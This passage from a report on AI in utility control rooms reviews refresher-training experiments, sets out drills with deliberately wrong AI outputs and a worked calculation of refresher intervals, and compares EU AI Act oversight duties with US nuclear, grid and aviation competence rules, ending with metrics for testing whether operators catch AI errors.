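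Kluge also distinguishes rare tasks that follow a written procedure, such as starting up a plant, from unforeseen situations that operators have to work out for themselves. Repeated practice suits the procedural tasks. For unforeseen situations, operators need to practice on varied cases and discuss each one afterward, since the next emergency won't match any of them exactly.

In one of Kluge's experiments, people learned to start up a simulated plant and then didn't need to do it for three weeks. During that time, one group spent 20-minute sessions on routine operation. Kluge concludes that normal operation alone does not keep people ready for non-routine situations. A task therefore shouldn't be dropped from refresher training just because operators work at the same screen every day.

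### Practice, tests and mental rehearsal

Most of the experiments that compare refresher methods use a similar design, in which people learn a procedure, get a refresher a week later, and carry out the procedure a week after that. Kluge outlines two such experiments from 2014, with 68 people each, on the 11-step start-up of a simulated plant.

In the first experiment, people either practised the start-up again or had to demonstrate it. Both methods preserved the skill, but the demonstration took more mental effort. In the second, people either rehearsed the steps mentally or answered questions about the procedure. They still knew the procedure but had become moderately worse at carrying it out.

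Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, compared methods more directly in three studies of 80 engineering students each. The students had to start up a simulated waste water plant within three or four minutes while also reporting the level of one tank at regular intervals. A week after two hours of training, they did one of four things:

- The practice group started up the plant four times with the manual open.
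- The test group had a single attempt, alone and without the manual, after reading that a town's water supply depended on it.
- The mental rehearsal group spent about half an hour on exercises such as putting the steps in order and finding errors in a faulty sequence.
- The fourth group had no refresher.

A week later, everyone started up the plant from memory. The table shows their mistakes as a percentage of all possible mistakes. Right after training, the groups had averaged between 11% and 27%.

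| Start-up procedure | Practice | Single test | Mental rehearsal | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 steps in a fixed order | 26% | 39% | 42% | 53% |
| 13 steps, then one of two branches | 35% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| Two sequences at the same time | 35% | 48% | 43% | 64% |

Practice led to the fewest mistakes in each study, and its advantage over the single test was statistically significant across the three studies. The single test and mental rehearsal led to about the same number of mistakes. For the branching procedure, the three refreshers taken together were not significantly better than no refresher on either mistakes or output.

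The output figures for the branching procedure are a reason for caution about mental rehearsal. Students who had rehearsed mentally produced less than one litre of purified gas on average, compared with about 350 litres at the end of training. The test group produced 160 litres and the practice group 106, a difference that could be due to chance.

Frank and Kluge conclude that no one method is best, but suggest that a skill test may be the most worthwhile because it takes less time. That is debatable, because the practice group did four start-ups and the test group only one, so the comparison partly measures how much people practised. A utility can use both practice and testing. An operator can try the task once from memory, which shows what she has forgotten, and then repeat it with the procedure open until it goes smoothly.

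Even a small refresher may be better than nothing, but a video is at best a supplement. Marina Klostermann, who led the review of skill decay in high-risk industries, says that watching a video can bring skills back (Ruhr University Bochum, 2022), but the experiment with videos in that review found no such benefit. She also advises fitting the refresher to the person, because less experienced staff gain more from hands-on exercises than from going over a task in their heads.

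### Practice and stress

Operators have to perform in an emergency while managers watch them. In *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress* (2019), Kluge, Silbert and colleagues tested whether a refresher protects people against this pressure. They trained 76 engineering students on the 13-step start-up, and about half practised it again a week later.

Two weeks after the training, some students in each half did a mock job interview and mental arithmetic on camera, in front of two unfriendly assessors in white coats. The rest did similar tasks without an audience. Saliva samples confirmed that facing the assessors had raised students' cortisol, a stress hormone. Everyone then had to start up the plant from memory.

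On the first attempt, students who had taken the refresher produced about 267 litres of gas, and the others produced about 138. The groups had averaged about 355 litres at the end of training, so those without a refresher had lost around 60% of their output in two weeks. Stress did not significantly affect output, but it made students worse at the side task of reporting a tank level every 50 seconds, and the refresher did not reduce this effect. A stressed operator might similarly carry out a valve sequence correctly but forget to watch the tank, so it is sensible to have someone else watch it.

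By the third attempt, students without a refresher did about as well as the rest. This is why the task list records whether a second try is possible. Operators who fumble the switch to the conventional controller can usually try again and will probably relearn it quickly, but they may not get another chance after closing the wrong valve on a burst main.

The refresher almost doubled first-attempt output but had no effect on scores in a written knowledge test. Together with the 2014 results, this suggests that a written test is a poor way to check whether operators can still do a task.

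### Two trials in the chemical industry

Trials with industrial staff are rarer and harder to run. *Durch Auffrischung zum Kompetenzerhalt!* (Vogel, Gabriel and Kluge, 2025) reports on two.

At the German company Merck KGaA, second-year trainees used virtual-reality headsets to learn to make a chemical compound in a copy of a real plant. About four weeks later, some of them repeated the stage that contained two emergencies. After six weeks, the researchers tested everyone and could analyse the results of 24 trainees, 11 of whom had taken the refresher.

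In the emergency that trainees could prevent, they had two minutes to stop an overheated container from exploding. Those who had a refresher took 16 seconds on average, and the others took 38. This difference is significant in a one-sided test but would narrowly miss significance in the usual two-sided test. The refresher group also finished the whole stage in about 10 minutes, compared with 16 for the other group. It made fewer errors, but that difference was not significant, and the groups did equally well on a knowledge test.

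The trial's main weakness is that the refresher and the test used the same emergency. The refresher made no significant difference on the next stage, which had no emergency and gave trainees little guidance. The trial therefore shows that people respond faster to an emergency they have recently rehearsed, but not whether they would handle a different one better.

The other trial took place at the chemical company Covestro, where 45 employees had completed a teamwork and safety course six months earlier. They refreshed what they had learned in three half-hour sessions during their shifts. In the first, they used a card game to explain tools such as briefings and cross-checks to one another. In the second, they discussed common slips, and in the third, they decided how a fictional accident would unfold.

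The employees rated the sessions fairly well, but neither their reported use of the tools nor their overall score on a test of judgement changed significantly. Vogel and colleagues read this as a sign that the skills had held up. But the trial had no comparison group, so the skills might have held up without the sessions. The researchers had planned a comparison group but dropped it because it did not fit the company's operations.

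*What should I do now?* (Vogel, Conein and colleagues, 2025) summarises both trials more favourably than the longer German report. It describes fewer errors after the virtual-reality refresher and more teamwork behaviour after the team sessions, but neither gain is statistically significant in the German report.

Vogel and colleagues call such short refreshers inexpensive, and they do take little of the participants' time. But at least three staff accompanied each virtual-reality session of up to four trainees, and developing the team sessions took four full-day and nine half-day meetings. At a utility with two shift crews, that work would benefit very few people.

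### What students and short delays leave open

These experiments are more useful for choosing a refresher method than for deciding how often to train. The students learned the task in about two hours and then went one or two weeks without it, whereas an operator may have known her plant for 15 years but not isolated a main for three years. Frank and Kluge limit their conclusions to novices and to gaps of weeks. Licensed operators should do better than the students, but how much better is unknown.

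The advantage of practice could also shrink or grow over a year. A refresher that halves mistakes a week later may have little effect after 11 months. Most of the results come from one research group and one simulated plant, and all the laboratory tasks were procedures with known steps, so the results offer little guidance on how to keep diagnostic skills current. Diagnosis may be the skill operators need most when an AI fails.

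### Where to practise

A utility can run this training in several settings. In a full simulator, operators work in a copy of their control room connected to a model of the plant. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an emergency without touching any equipment. In a live manual shift, the crew runs the real plant without the AI for a planned period. In a plant-wide drill, control room operators, field crews and managers practise together, perhaps with neighbouring companies.

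The comparison below is a judgement based on what each setting involves, since actual costs vary greatly from plant to plant.

| Setting | Trains best | Leaves out | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulator | Diagnosis, procedures and control under time pressure | Field work | Buying it and keeping it matched to the plant | Operators learn habits that suit only the simulator |
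| Tabletop exercise | Who decides, whom to call, which site comes first | Handling the controls | A few staff-hours | People describe steps they could not carry out |
| Live manual shift | Control of the real process and keeping track of it | Emergencies | An extra person on shift | A mistake affects customers |
| Plant-wide drill | Teamwork between sites, communications, staffing | Repetition, since each person does few tasks | Often hundreds of staff-hours | A real emergency happens during the drill |

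A small waterworks may not be able to afford a full simulator and may not need one for every task. Kluge distinguishes between how closely a simulator resembles the control room and how closely it matches the thinking the job requires. For recalling a valve sequence, matching the thinking matters more, so a desktop program or a set of screenshots may be enough.

Field staff need to train on the real equipment or in a three-dimensional simulation. Kluge shows how different the same refinery pressure gauge looks at midday and at sunset. A tabletop exercise would not reveal that a valve is stiff or that a bush has grown over it.

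Kluge recommends training whole crews together so that members can practise coordinating. Crews change, so it also seems sensible to swap one member now and then.

### Running the real plant without the AI

Live manual practice is the only kind that also tests the equipment. It shows whether the hand controls still work, whether the raw readings are where the procedure lists them, and how many people the job takes. The 1996 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues suggests that it may also make operators better at catching the AI's errors.

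The utility can limit the risk by working out how long the worst mistake would take to do harm. The level in the town's tank, which has to stay between two and five metres, rises by at most 0.6 metres an hour and falls by 0.4 with the pumps off. If the session starts at 3.5 metres:

time to the upper limit = (5 − 3.5) ÷ 0.6 = 2.5 hours

time to the lower limit = (3.5 − 2) ÷ 0.4 = 3.75 hours

A two-hour session therefore can't overfill or empty the tank, even if the operator leaves the pumps at the wrong setting the whole time, as long as consumption doesn't rise much. Pressure can change much faster than the level, so the conventional limits on pump speed should stay on. The utility should decide beforehand when to end the session early, for example at any real alarm. A second person who knows the manual procedure should be in the room.

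The AI can keep running during a practice session without sending commands, so that the crew can return to it quickly. The operator shouldn't see its proposals, because following them wouldn't be practice at working without the AI.

These sessions should take place on quiet days at first. Later ones can include a busy morning or a night shift, so that operators also practise running the pumps by hand in harder conditions. Where a mistake could do serious harm within minutes, as in parts of a power grid or a nuclear plant, operators should practise in a simulator.

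### Drills in which the AI is wrong

If a drill starts with an announcement that the AI has failed, operators practise taking over but not recognising that they need to. In the 2003 blackout, skill at restoring the grid did little to help FirstEnergy's operators while they still trusted their screens. Some drills should therefore start like an ordinary shift, with an AI that appears to be working.

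The wrong outputs also have to be plausible, because anyone would question a forecast that the town will use no water tomorrow. A better exercise might start with a flow meter stuck at 200 cubic metres an hour. The AI runs the pumps at that rate and predicts a steady tank level, which looks normal. But the town is using 300 cubic metres an hour, so the level in a tank with an area of 500 square metres falls by 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2 metres an hour. An operator who compares the level with the prediction can find the error within an hour or so, whereas one who reads only the AI's summary may not notice until the low-level alarm.

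Other cases could include a recommendation based on yesterday's data, or a language model that cites a procedure the utility has withdrawn. The AI should be right throughout some sessions, so that operators don't learn to assume it is wrong in every drill. The evidence for such drills comes mainly from aviation, so trials with control room operators and AI would be useful.

Scenarios need to change between sessions while the required actions stay the same. In *Retention of military combat lifesaving skills during six months*, Landman, de Vries and Binsch (2022) tested soldiers in first aid, varying the story, the order of the scenarios and the cause and place of the injuries but always requiring the same actions. A water utility rehearsing a burst main could change the street, or have the operator learn of the burst from a customer's call instead of a pressure alarm.

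Trainers should present false outputs only in a simulator or on a separate copy of the AI's display, so that nobody acts on them in the real plant. The utility can announce the week of an on-site drill but not the hour. The drill also needs an agreed phrase that means "this is real", and someone outside the drill to keep watching the plant.

After each session, the trainer should review it with the crew. Kluge recommends discussing the signs that were visible, the actions they required and what the case had in common with earlier ones. If the session simulated a faulty AI, the most useful question is probably which reading first made the operator doubt it.

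### Setting the interval

To set an interval, the utility needs to decide how low the chance of success may fall, and estimate how fast it falls. The following curve is invented to show the method. Suppose that 95% of operators can isolate a burst main correctly straight after training, and that without practice the share falls as

success after t months = 95% × e^(−t/12)

where e is about 2.718. If the utility wants the share to stay at 80% or above, the refresher is due after

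t = 12 × ln(95 ÷ 80) = 12 × 0.172 = 2.1 months

With a yearly refresher, success would have fallen to 35% just before the next one. The 12 in the formula is the decay constant, in months, and a larger constant means slower forgetting. The interval is proportional to it, so a skill that fades half as fast needs a refresher half as often:

| Decay constant | Due if success must stay above 90% | Above 80% | Above 70% |
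|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 days | 1.0 month | 1.8 months |
| 12 months | 20 days | 2.1 months | 3.7 months |
| 24 months | 1.3 months | 4.1 months | 7.3 months |
| 48 months | 2.6 months | 8.2 months | 14.7 months |

If a skill fades quickly, few utilities could keep success above 90% through practice alone. It may be better to make the skill less necessary, for example by numbering valves in the order operators should close them. Kluge describes software that highlights the next step on the screen and might partly compensate for lost skill. Such software would have to keep working when the AI is unavailable.

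Published decay rates vary too much to establish a single refresher interval. Landman and colleagues cite a review, mainly of medical skills, that found losses of about 30% to 60% six months after training. On a curve of this shape, meeting the 80% standard would require a refresher every one to three months. In another review they cite, some studies of advanced life support found losses of only 3% to 7% at six months, which would allow more than a year between refreshers. These intervals are rough because the reported losses don't correspond exactly to success rates.

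Real forgetting may also differ from this curve. Landman and colleagues note that in several medical studies, most of the loss came within the first three months. A new operator's first refresher should therefore come early, and the gaps between later ones can lengthen if she keeps passing. Kluge also recommends widening the gaps between practice sessions.

### Testing before the refresher

The utility's own staff are the best source of data on how quickly skills decay, but many organisations fail to collect it. Landman and colleagues point out that staff are usually tested after the refresher, which shows that they can do the task that day but not how well they could have done it the day before. An operator can therefore have a perfect training record despite having been unable to handle a real emergency for months before the refresher.

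Landman and colleagues tested 40 Dutch soldiers immediately after first-aid training, after two months and after six months. They asked the soldiers not to practise in between if possible. Each test consisted of two 20-minute scenarios with a medical mannequin. Performance had already dropped at two months, and after six months the soldiers made almost six critical errors per scenario. The researchers advise an extra refresher within two months of the initial training.

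A utility can do the same by starting each refresher session with one attempt at a task, without notes or a warm-up. It should not tell operators in advance which task they will get, because they would look it up the night before. The result should not count against them, or they will have a reason to prepare.

The results then give a decay constant. Suppose 15 of 20 operators succeed three months after training:

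decay constant = 3 ÷ ln(95 ÷ 75) = 12.7 months

For the 80% standard, this gives an interval of 2.2 months. But with only 20 people, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%, so the interval could be anywhere from less than one month to more than seven. One round of tests is weak evidence for longer gaps between refreshers. The utility can combine results from several rounds, count errors at each step as well as passes and failures, and start with a short interval that it lengthens only after repeated good results.

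### A sample year for one crew

This plan is for a water company's shift crew of four, two in the control room and two in the field. It uses the two-month interval from the invented curve, and the hours are illustrative. Where the law sets minimum training hours, they take precedence over the ones here.

| Activity | Times a year | Hours each time | Hours per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt a top-priority task from memory, then practise it with the procedure | 6 | 1.5 | 9 |
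| Run the plant without the AI | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Full simulator, with wrong AI outputs and unannounced failures | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Tabletop exercise | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Walk-through at a pumping station, using the hand controls | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Plant-wide drill and discussion | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | | | 54 |

The crew runs the plant during 24 of these hours, so each person is away from normal work for 30 hours, just under 2% of a 1,700-hour working year. For four people, the utility has to cover 120 staff-hours, plus 24 for the experienced colleague who sits in on the live sessions. A company without a full simulator could rent time on one or use a desktop version.

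Each session, held every two months, has time for one or two tasks. All six sessions in a year should include isolating a burst main, because the two-month interval was calculated for that task. Gauge faults and radio work can alternate in the remaining time. Newcomers who have only worked with the AI need a full course in running the plant without it before they join this schedule.

The plan also needs spare dates for missed sessions. At Covestro, one group waited 75 days for a session due a week after the first, and leave and sickness will cause similar gaps elsewhere. If sessions run every two months, an operator who misses one would go four months without practice. By then, success on the invented curve has fallen to 68%.

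If the utility can't afford the full plan, it could run the live sessions every second month and the plant-wide drill every other year. It should cut the two-monthly attempts last, because only they measure how fast the crew forgets. After a year, those results should replace the invented curve, and they will probably show that some tasks need less practice than planned and others more.

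## What laws, standards and official guidance require

Few utilities are legally required to give their operators as much training as that sample year includes. Two separate sets of rules can apply to a control room that uses AI. One requires human oversight of certain AI systems, and the EU has developed these rules furthest. The other requires operators to stay competent whatever technology they use, and its most detailed examples come from American nuclear, grid and aviation regulators.

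### Oversight duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its strictest requirements for AI it classes as high-risk. It divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which supplies the AI, and the deployer, which uses it. In a control room, the deployer is usually the utility.

The provider's duties are in Article 14. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable overseers to:

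- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, such as a utility using AI, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and tell affected workers and their representatives before using it at a workplace. If a utility has reason to think that the AI presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend use of the system.

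These duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues require for effective oversight, including the power to intervene and enough knowledge to do it well. But neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing an output. Article 26 requires "competence" but doesn't set training hours, a refresher interval or a test. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act also doesn't prohibit fully automated operation.

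The AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but it requires suppliers only to enable people to stay aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on suppliers overlooks how design and context cause the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. A supplier could probably meet much of this requirement with a page in the manual and an on-screen warning, but a similar prompt made no difference in Skitka's second experiment.

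### Which infrastructure AI counts as high-risk

The Act's high-risk list includes safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience or optimising performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

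The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, shows how the Commission would draw the line:

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand; warning the control room of a coming outage |
| Water | Acting as a pressure sensor; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
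| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Analysing traffic without changing anything |
| Gas | No example | Predicting maintenance needs where separate safety systems keep working |

Most advisory AI in control rooms would therefore fall outside the oversight duties. The Commission reasons that a system that warns of outages only adds to the operator's options, and that a wrong warning causes no outage. This reasoning covers false alarms but not missed warnings. Operators who rely on the system may take silence to mean that the grid is healthy, as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003. The Commission also excludes forecasts of grid imbalances, although it acknowledges that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability.

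Some of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. Anomaly detection on a grid is high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions, but another example excludes anomaly detection because a human operator checks the results. In that second example, the Commission treats the operator's presence as a reason not to require that the operator's oversight be effective.

In 2026, the law firm McCann FitzGerald summarised the Commission's draft guidelines on the subject. According to its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, an AI system falls into this high-risk category only if the organisation using it is a "critical entity", a status that national governments assign under a separate EU directive. The same pump controller could therefore fall into the category at a city's water company but not at a small town's waterworks.

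The demand forecast for the town's water supply would almost certainly fall outside the definition of a safety component. An AI that runs the pumps to save electricity is harder to classify. It may count if its failure could flood a street, even though its purpose is to save money. But if a conventional controller reliably blocks dangerous commands, the utility has a good argument that the AI doesn't count. That reading would at least reward utilities for installing independent limits.

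The Act's AI literacy duty, which the 2026 amendments softened, also applies to AI outside the high-risk class. Utilities and suppliers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

### When the EU duties begin

The oversight duties for infrastructure AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment, the date is 2 August 2028.

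Systems already in service before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that sells one unit before then can go on selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. A utility could therefore install an exempt system in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Many waterworks belong to local councils and may need legal advice on whether they count as public authorities. It is also unclear whether retraining a model to correct drift would count as a significant design change.

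Nobody has settled how authorities will check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a stop button exists, but not whether operators would recognise when to press it.

Technical standards may eventually fill some of the gaps. Sharma and Pursiainen cite ISO/IEC TS 8200, a voluntary specification from 2024 that covers how observable an AI system is, how control passes between machine and person, and how to verify that people can control the system. A utility could refer to it in a purchase contract without waiting for a law to require it.

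### State rules in America

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly protects people's freedom to use computing, but it also requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure, wholly or partly, to have a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must take account of recognised frameworks, such as the one from NIST, the US standards institute. The law doesn't require training for operators.

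On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days. The order covers gas, water and electric utilities, according to Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (2026). WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* says officials called it one of the first efforts of its kind in the country. The commission will review how utilities use AI and which types they use, then decide what rules it needs.

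In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, petitioned the state's utility regulator to review AI that helps manage electric, gas and water systems, according to Keller's *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (2026). The petition asks for details of each AI system, including the level of human oversight and the role of outside suppliers, as WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* reports.

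The question about oversight is useful, but a utility could answer it by writing "human in the loop" beside every system. A regulator would learn more by also asking how many of the AI's errors operators caught last year and when a crew last ran the plant without the AI.

### Nuclear operators

The rules on operator competence are older and much more specific. The figures below come from the American texts in force in 2025. Nuclear plants should check for changes, because a May 2025 executive order directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise its regulations wholesale within 18 months.

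The NRC's regulations for reactor operators, 10 CFR Part 55, require an operator to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in that role every calendar quarter to keep a licence active. An operator who falls short must work at least 40 hours under the direction of a licensed colleague before returning to normal duty. Those hours include a plant tour and a review of shift handover procedures.

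Besides spending time on shift, each operator follows a requalification programme that lasts no more than two years and then starts again. It includes a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test, in which operators must show they can handle the plant in normal and emergency conditions. Those who perform poorly need extra training.

Part 55 also lists tasks that operators must carry out in the plant or on a simulator, some every year and others every two years. The annual tasks include starting up the reactor, shutting it down, and manually controlling the feedwater (the water that the plant turns into steam) during start-up and shutdown. Feedwater flow is normally controlled automatically, so this task gives operators practice at controlling it themselves.

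The minimum number of shifts is based on the same idea as the joint guidance's second claim, that doing the job keeps people trained for an emergency. If AI took over more of the work, operators would get less practice while still meeting the requirement of 56 hours a quarter. The NRC also relies on an annual test, which could reveal a loss of skill that the shift records would miss.

### Grid operators

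NERC's standards are mandatory for organisations that run the high-voltage American grid, but they mostly don't cover local distribution. Operators in the main control rooms must hold a NERC certificate. To keep it, they need 140 to 200 hours of continuing education every three years, depending on the certificate, including at least 30 hours in simulations.

The training standard, PER-005-2, requires each company to list the real-time tasks that matter for reliability, train its operators in them, and verify at least once that each operator can perform their assigned tasks. The company must verify this again within six months when a task is added or changed, and a new AI tool could well change one. But the standard doesn't require regular retests for tasks that stay the same, so an operator could pass once and lose the skill later. Companies responsible for the most critical limits on the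 grid must also provide emergency training with a simulator or similar technology.

Restoring a grid after a blackout has its own schedule:

| Who | What NERC requires | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Control room operators | Training in the restoration plan | Every year |
| Field staff with unusual restoration tasks | At least two hours of training | Every two calendar years |
| Regional coordinators | Two drills, exercises or simulations | Every year |
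| Main and backup control centres | A test of the move to the backup, which must then run for at least two hours | Every year |

These requirements come from standards EOP-005-3, EOP-006-3 and EOP-008-2. The test of the backup control centre is the closest to a drill for losing technology. But if the backup centre runs the same AI as the main one, operators can complete the test without ever working unaided.

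Another standard, TOP-010-1(i), requires control rooms to have a monitor that alerts operators when their alarm processor has stopped working, a failure that contributed to the 2003 blackout. A utility that uses AI to generate alarms would be wise to monitor the AI in the same way, whether or not the standard covers it.

The United States has no equivalent national programme for water operators. The states license them and generally require some continuing education for renewal. An operator may therefore be able to keep renewing a licence for many years without showing that she can isolate a burst main.

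### Airline pilots

Aviation comes closest to a legal duty to practise without automation. Part 121 of the US aviation regulations, which covers airlines, requires pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Captains also need a proficiency check every 12 months, and either another check or a simulator course every six months.

Section 121.423 requires airlines to train pilots in a full simulator to fly by hand at low speed, during an instrument departure and arrival, and after the airspeed readings become unreliable, as they did on Air France 447. Pilots also practise recovering from a full stall. Airlines repeat some of these exercises every two years and others every three, although airlines with an approved alternative programme can use other intervals.

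The duty applies only in the simulator. The Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand on normal flights when conditions are suitable, but it does not require this. The 747 study also suggests that a rule about manual flying can leave out the skills that fade most.

### Guidance that asks for more

The December 2025 joint guidance on AI in operational technology is voluntary. It has no deadline or penalties, and a utility can adopt only parts of it. Its advice on thresholds for switching away from the AI and on preserving manual skills goes further than the EU's articles on oversight.

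CI Fortify recommends more demanding preparation, although it addresses cyberattacks. CISA launched it on 5 May 2026 and modelled it on Australian advice from the previous year. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the guidance says utilities should assume that in a conflict their telephone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable and that attackers will already have some access to their operational technology. Utilities should be able to cut their vital systems off from other networks and run them safely "for weeks to months". They should also practise replacing equipment and switching to manual operation in case isolation fails.

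CISA, ASD's ACSC and other partners issued a guide to isolation on 28 July 2026. Under the guide, a utility first identifies the fewest systems it needs to deliver its essential service, and how much of that service its most important customers need. It then maps every connection to those systems, including links to cloud services and suppliers, and builds points where it can cut them. The guide warns that isolation will trigger manual processes and that utilities must consider how to operate this way for an extended period. It also recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because a test of one system may miss something that another depends on.

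The effect of isolation on an AI depends on where the AI runs. If the town's demand forecast comes from a supplier's cloud, an isolation drill cuts it off, so operators get real practice without it. If the AI runs on a server inside the isolated network, it may keep controlling the pumps throughout the drill. The utility would then pass the drill even if nobody on the shift could run the plant without the AI. It might also discover too late that the AI depends on a weather forecast from outside the network. A utility can fix this cheaply by switching the AI off for part of each isolation drill.

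CISA has begun assessing some utilities' preparations in a pilot phase. The regional offices central to that work have lost many staff. CISA has permission to hire 329 people across the agency to fill critical vacancies, but it is unlikely to visit many small waterworks soon.

Voluntary guidance can still have legal consequences. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), expects CI Fortify to be hard to ignore after an incident and to raise expectations in regulatory examinations, insurance disputes and lawsuits. Law firms have an interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible, because a utility that had never rehearsed manual operation would have trouble explaining why it ignored official advice to do so.

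### How the two bodies of rules compare

| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires | Interval or test | Practice without automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Oversight of AI* | | | | |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI | People who can understand, override and stop the AI | None set | Not mentioned |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Users of AI that controls critical infrastructure | A risk management policy | None for operators | Not mentioned |
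| New York's order | Gas, water and electric utilities | Reports on AI use | Reports twice a year | Not mentioned |
| *Operator competence* | | | | |
| 10 CFR Part 55 | Nuclear operators | Time on shift, training and tests | 56 or 60 hours a quarter; operating test every year | Yes, for listed manual tasks |
| NERC standards | Operators of the high-voltage grid | Certification, training and drills | Restoration training and backup test every year | Not specifically |
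| Part 121 | Airline pilots | Recent flying, checks and simulator training | Checks at least yearly for captains; manual exercises every two or three years | Yes, for hand flying |

The rules on AI contain many requirements for the machine but few for keeping people able to work without it. The competence rules set hours, intervals and tests, but they were written with conventional automation in mind. A utility could comply with both sets of rules even if its certified operators had never used the AI's stop button on a working plant.

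### Whether any rule requires practice without the AI

None of these rules expressly requires operators to practise without an AI that normally runs their process, though the nuclear and aviation rules can have that effect for particular tasks. If a nuclear plant let AI control the feedwater during start-up, its operators would still have to control it by hand once a year. But they would not have to do the same for a new task the AI had taken over unless someone had added that task to the list.

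A lawyer could find in Article 26 an implied duty to keep operators' emergency skills current. A utility that must suspend a risky AI system has to be able to run the plant without it, or shut the plant down. Its overseers must also be competent to do their job, which includes deciding not to use the AI. On this reading, a utility whose operators cannot manage without the AI has not given them real authority to switch it off. This argument is reasonable but rests on interpretation, and it doesn't establish how often operators should practise.

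### The case for a duty

The main argument for an explicit duty to practise is that utilities have little incentive to do so voluntarily. Practice costs money every year, while the failure it prepares for may not come for a decade, and customers bear much of the harm when it does. A manager under pressure to cut costs will find it easy to postpone a drill, particularly when the AI has worked well all year.

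If regulators wait for a serious accident before requiring practice of emergency skills, some plants may have nobody left who can teach them. Airlines and nuclear plants show that such rules are workable, at least in industries with large training budgets.

Nobody knows how fast control room operators lose their skills when AI runs the process. A duty would also help to answer that question, because it would produce results from hundreds of utilities.

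### The case against, and the cost to small utilities

The evidence on refresher training does not yet support a particular interval, so a rule that set one for every plant would be largely a guess. Practising on a live system also carries some risk of causing the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. Where a conventional controller can take over from the AI, requiring operators to practise manual control might be unnecessary.

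A rule could also have unwelcome side effects. If regulators required practice only where AI operates equipment, a utility might avoid the requirement by describing its AI as advisory and keeping an operator to approve every command without reading it. Or it might hold the required drill at a quiet time, with its best crew.

Small utilities would pay more per customer. Take a modest duty under which each operator runs the plant without the AI for two hours every quarter, with a second person present, and takes a four-hour test once a year with an assessor. The second person's time comes to eight hours, and the test takes eight more between the two people, so each operator needs 16 extra staff-hours a year. In the first year, the utility also spends 80 hours on writing procedures and test cases. At an invented cost of $60 an hour:

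| First-year cost | Small waterworks | Large water company |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 4 | 40 |
| Customers | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Practice and tests | $3,840 | $38,400 |
| Procedures and test cases | $4,800 | $4,800 |
| Cost per customer | $4.32 | $0.22 |

The small waterworks pays about 20 times as much per customer. The sum is still modest, but staff may be harder to find. Four operators cover every hour of the week, so there may be no second person to sit in on a session and nobody qualified to assess the test. Regulators could reduce the burden by supplying standard test cases, and neighbouring utilities could share an assessor.

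On balance, a narrow duty looks justified. It would apply only where the fallback depends on people and the AI either operates equipment or issues commands that operators routinely approve. Utilities would have to show once a year that an ordinary shift, chosen at random, can take over from the AI within the time the plant allows. They could decide how much practice their crews need to pass, and a utility with a reliable conventional controller would only have to show that its operators can switch to it. A small waterworks that uses AI only for advice would have no new duty.

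## Testing whether the oversight works

To test human oversight at a utility, an assessor has to seed artificial faults and run drills with the AI switched off. The utility can't learn how well its operators catch the AI's errors by waiting for real ones, because a good AI makes few errors, and those that everyone misses may never come to light.

### What to measure

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. A single plant has too few serious accidents to show whether oversight does this, so an assessor has to measure the steps that would prevent an accident.

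| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Share of AI errors caught | Seeded errors caught in time ÷ all seeded errors |
| Time to notice | From the start of the error to the operator's first question or action |
| Correct diagnosis | Share of caught errors whose cause the operator named correctly |
| Wrong overrides | Correct outputs the operator rejected ÷ all correct outputs shown |
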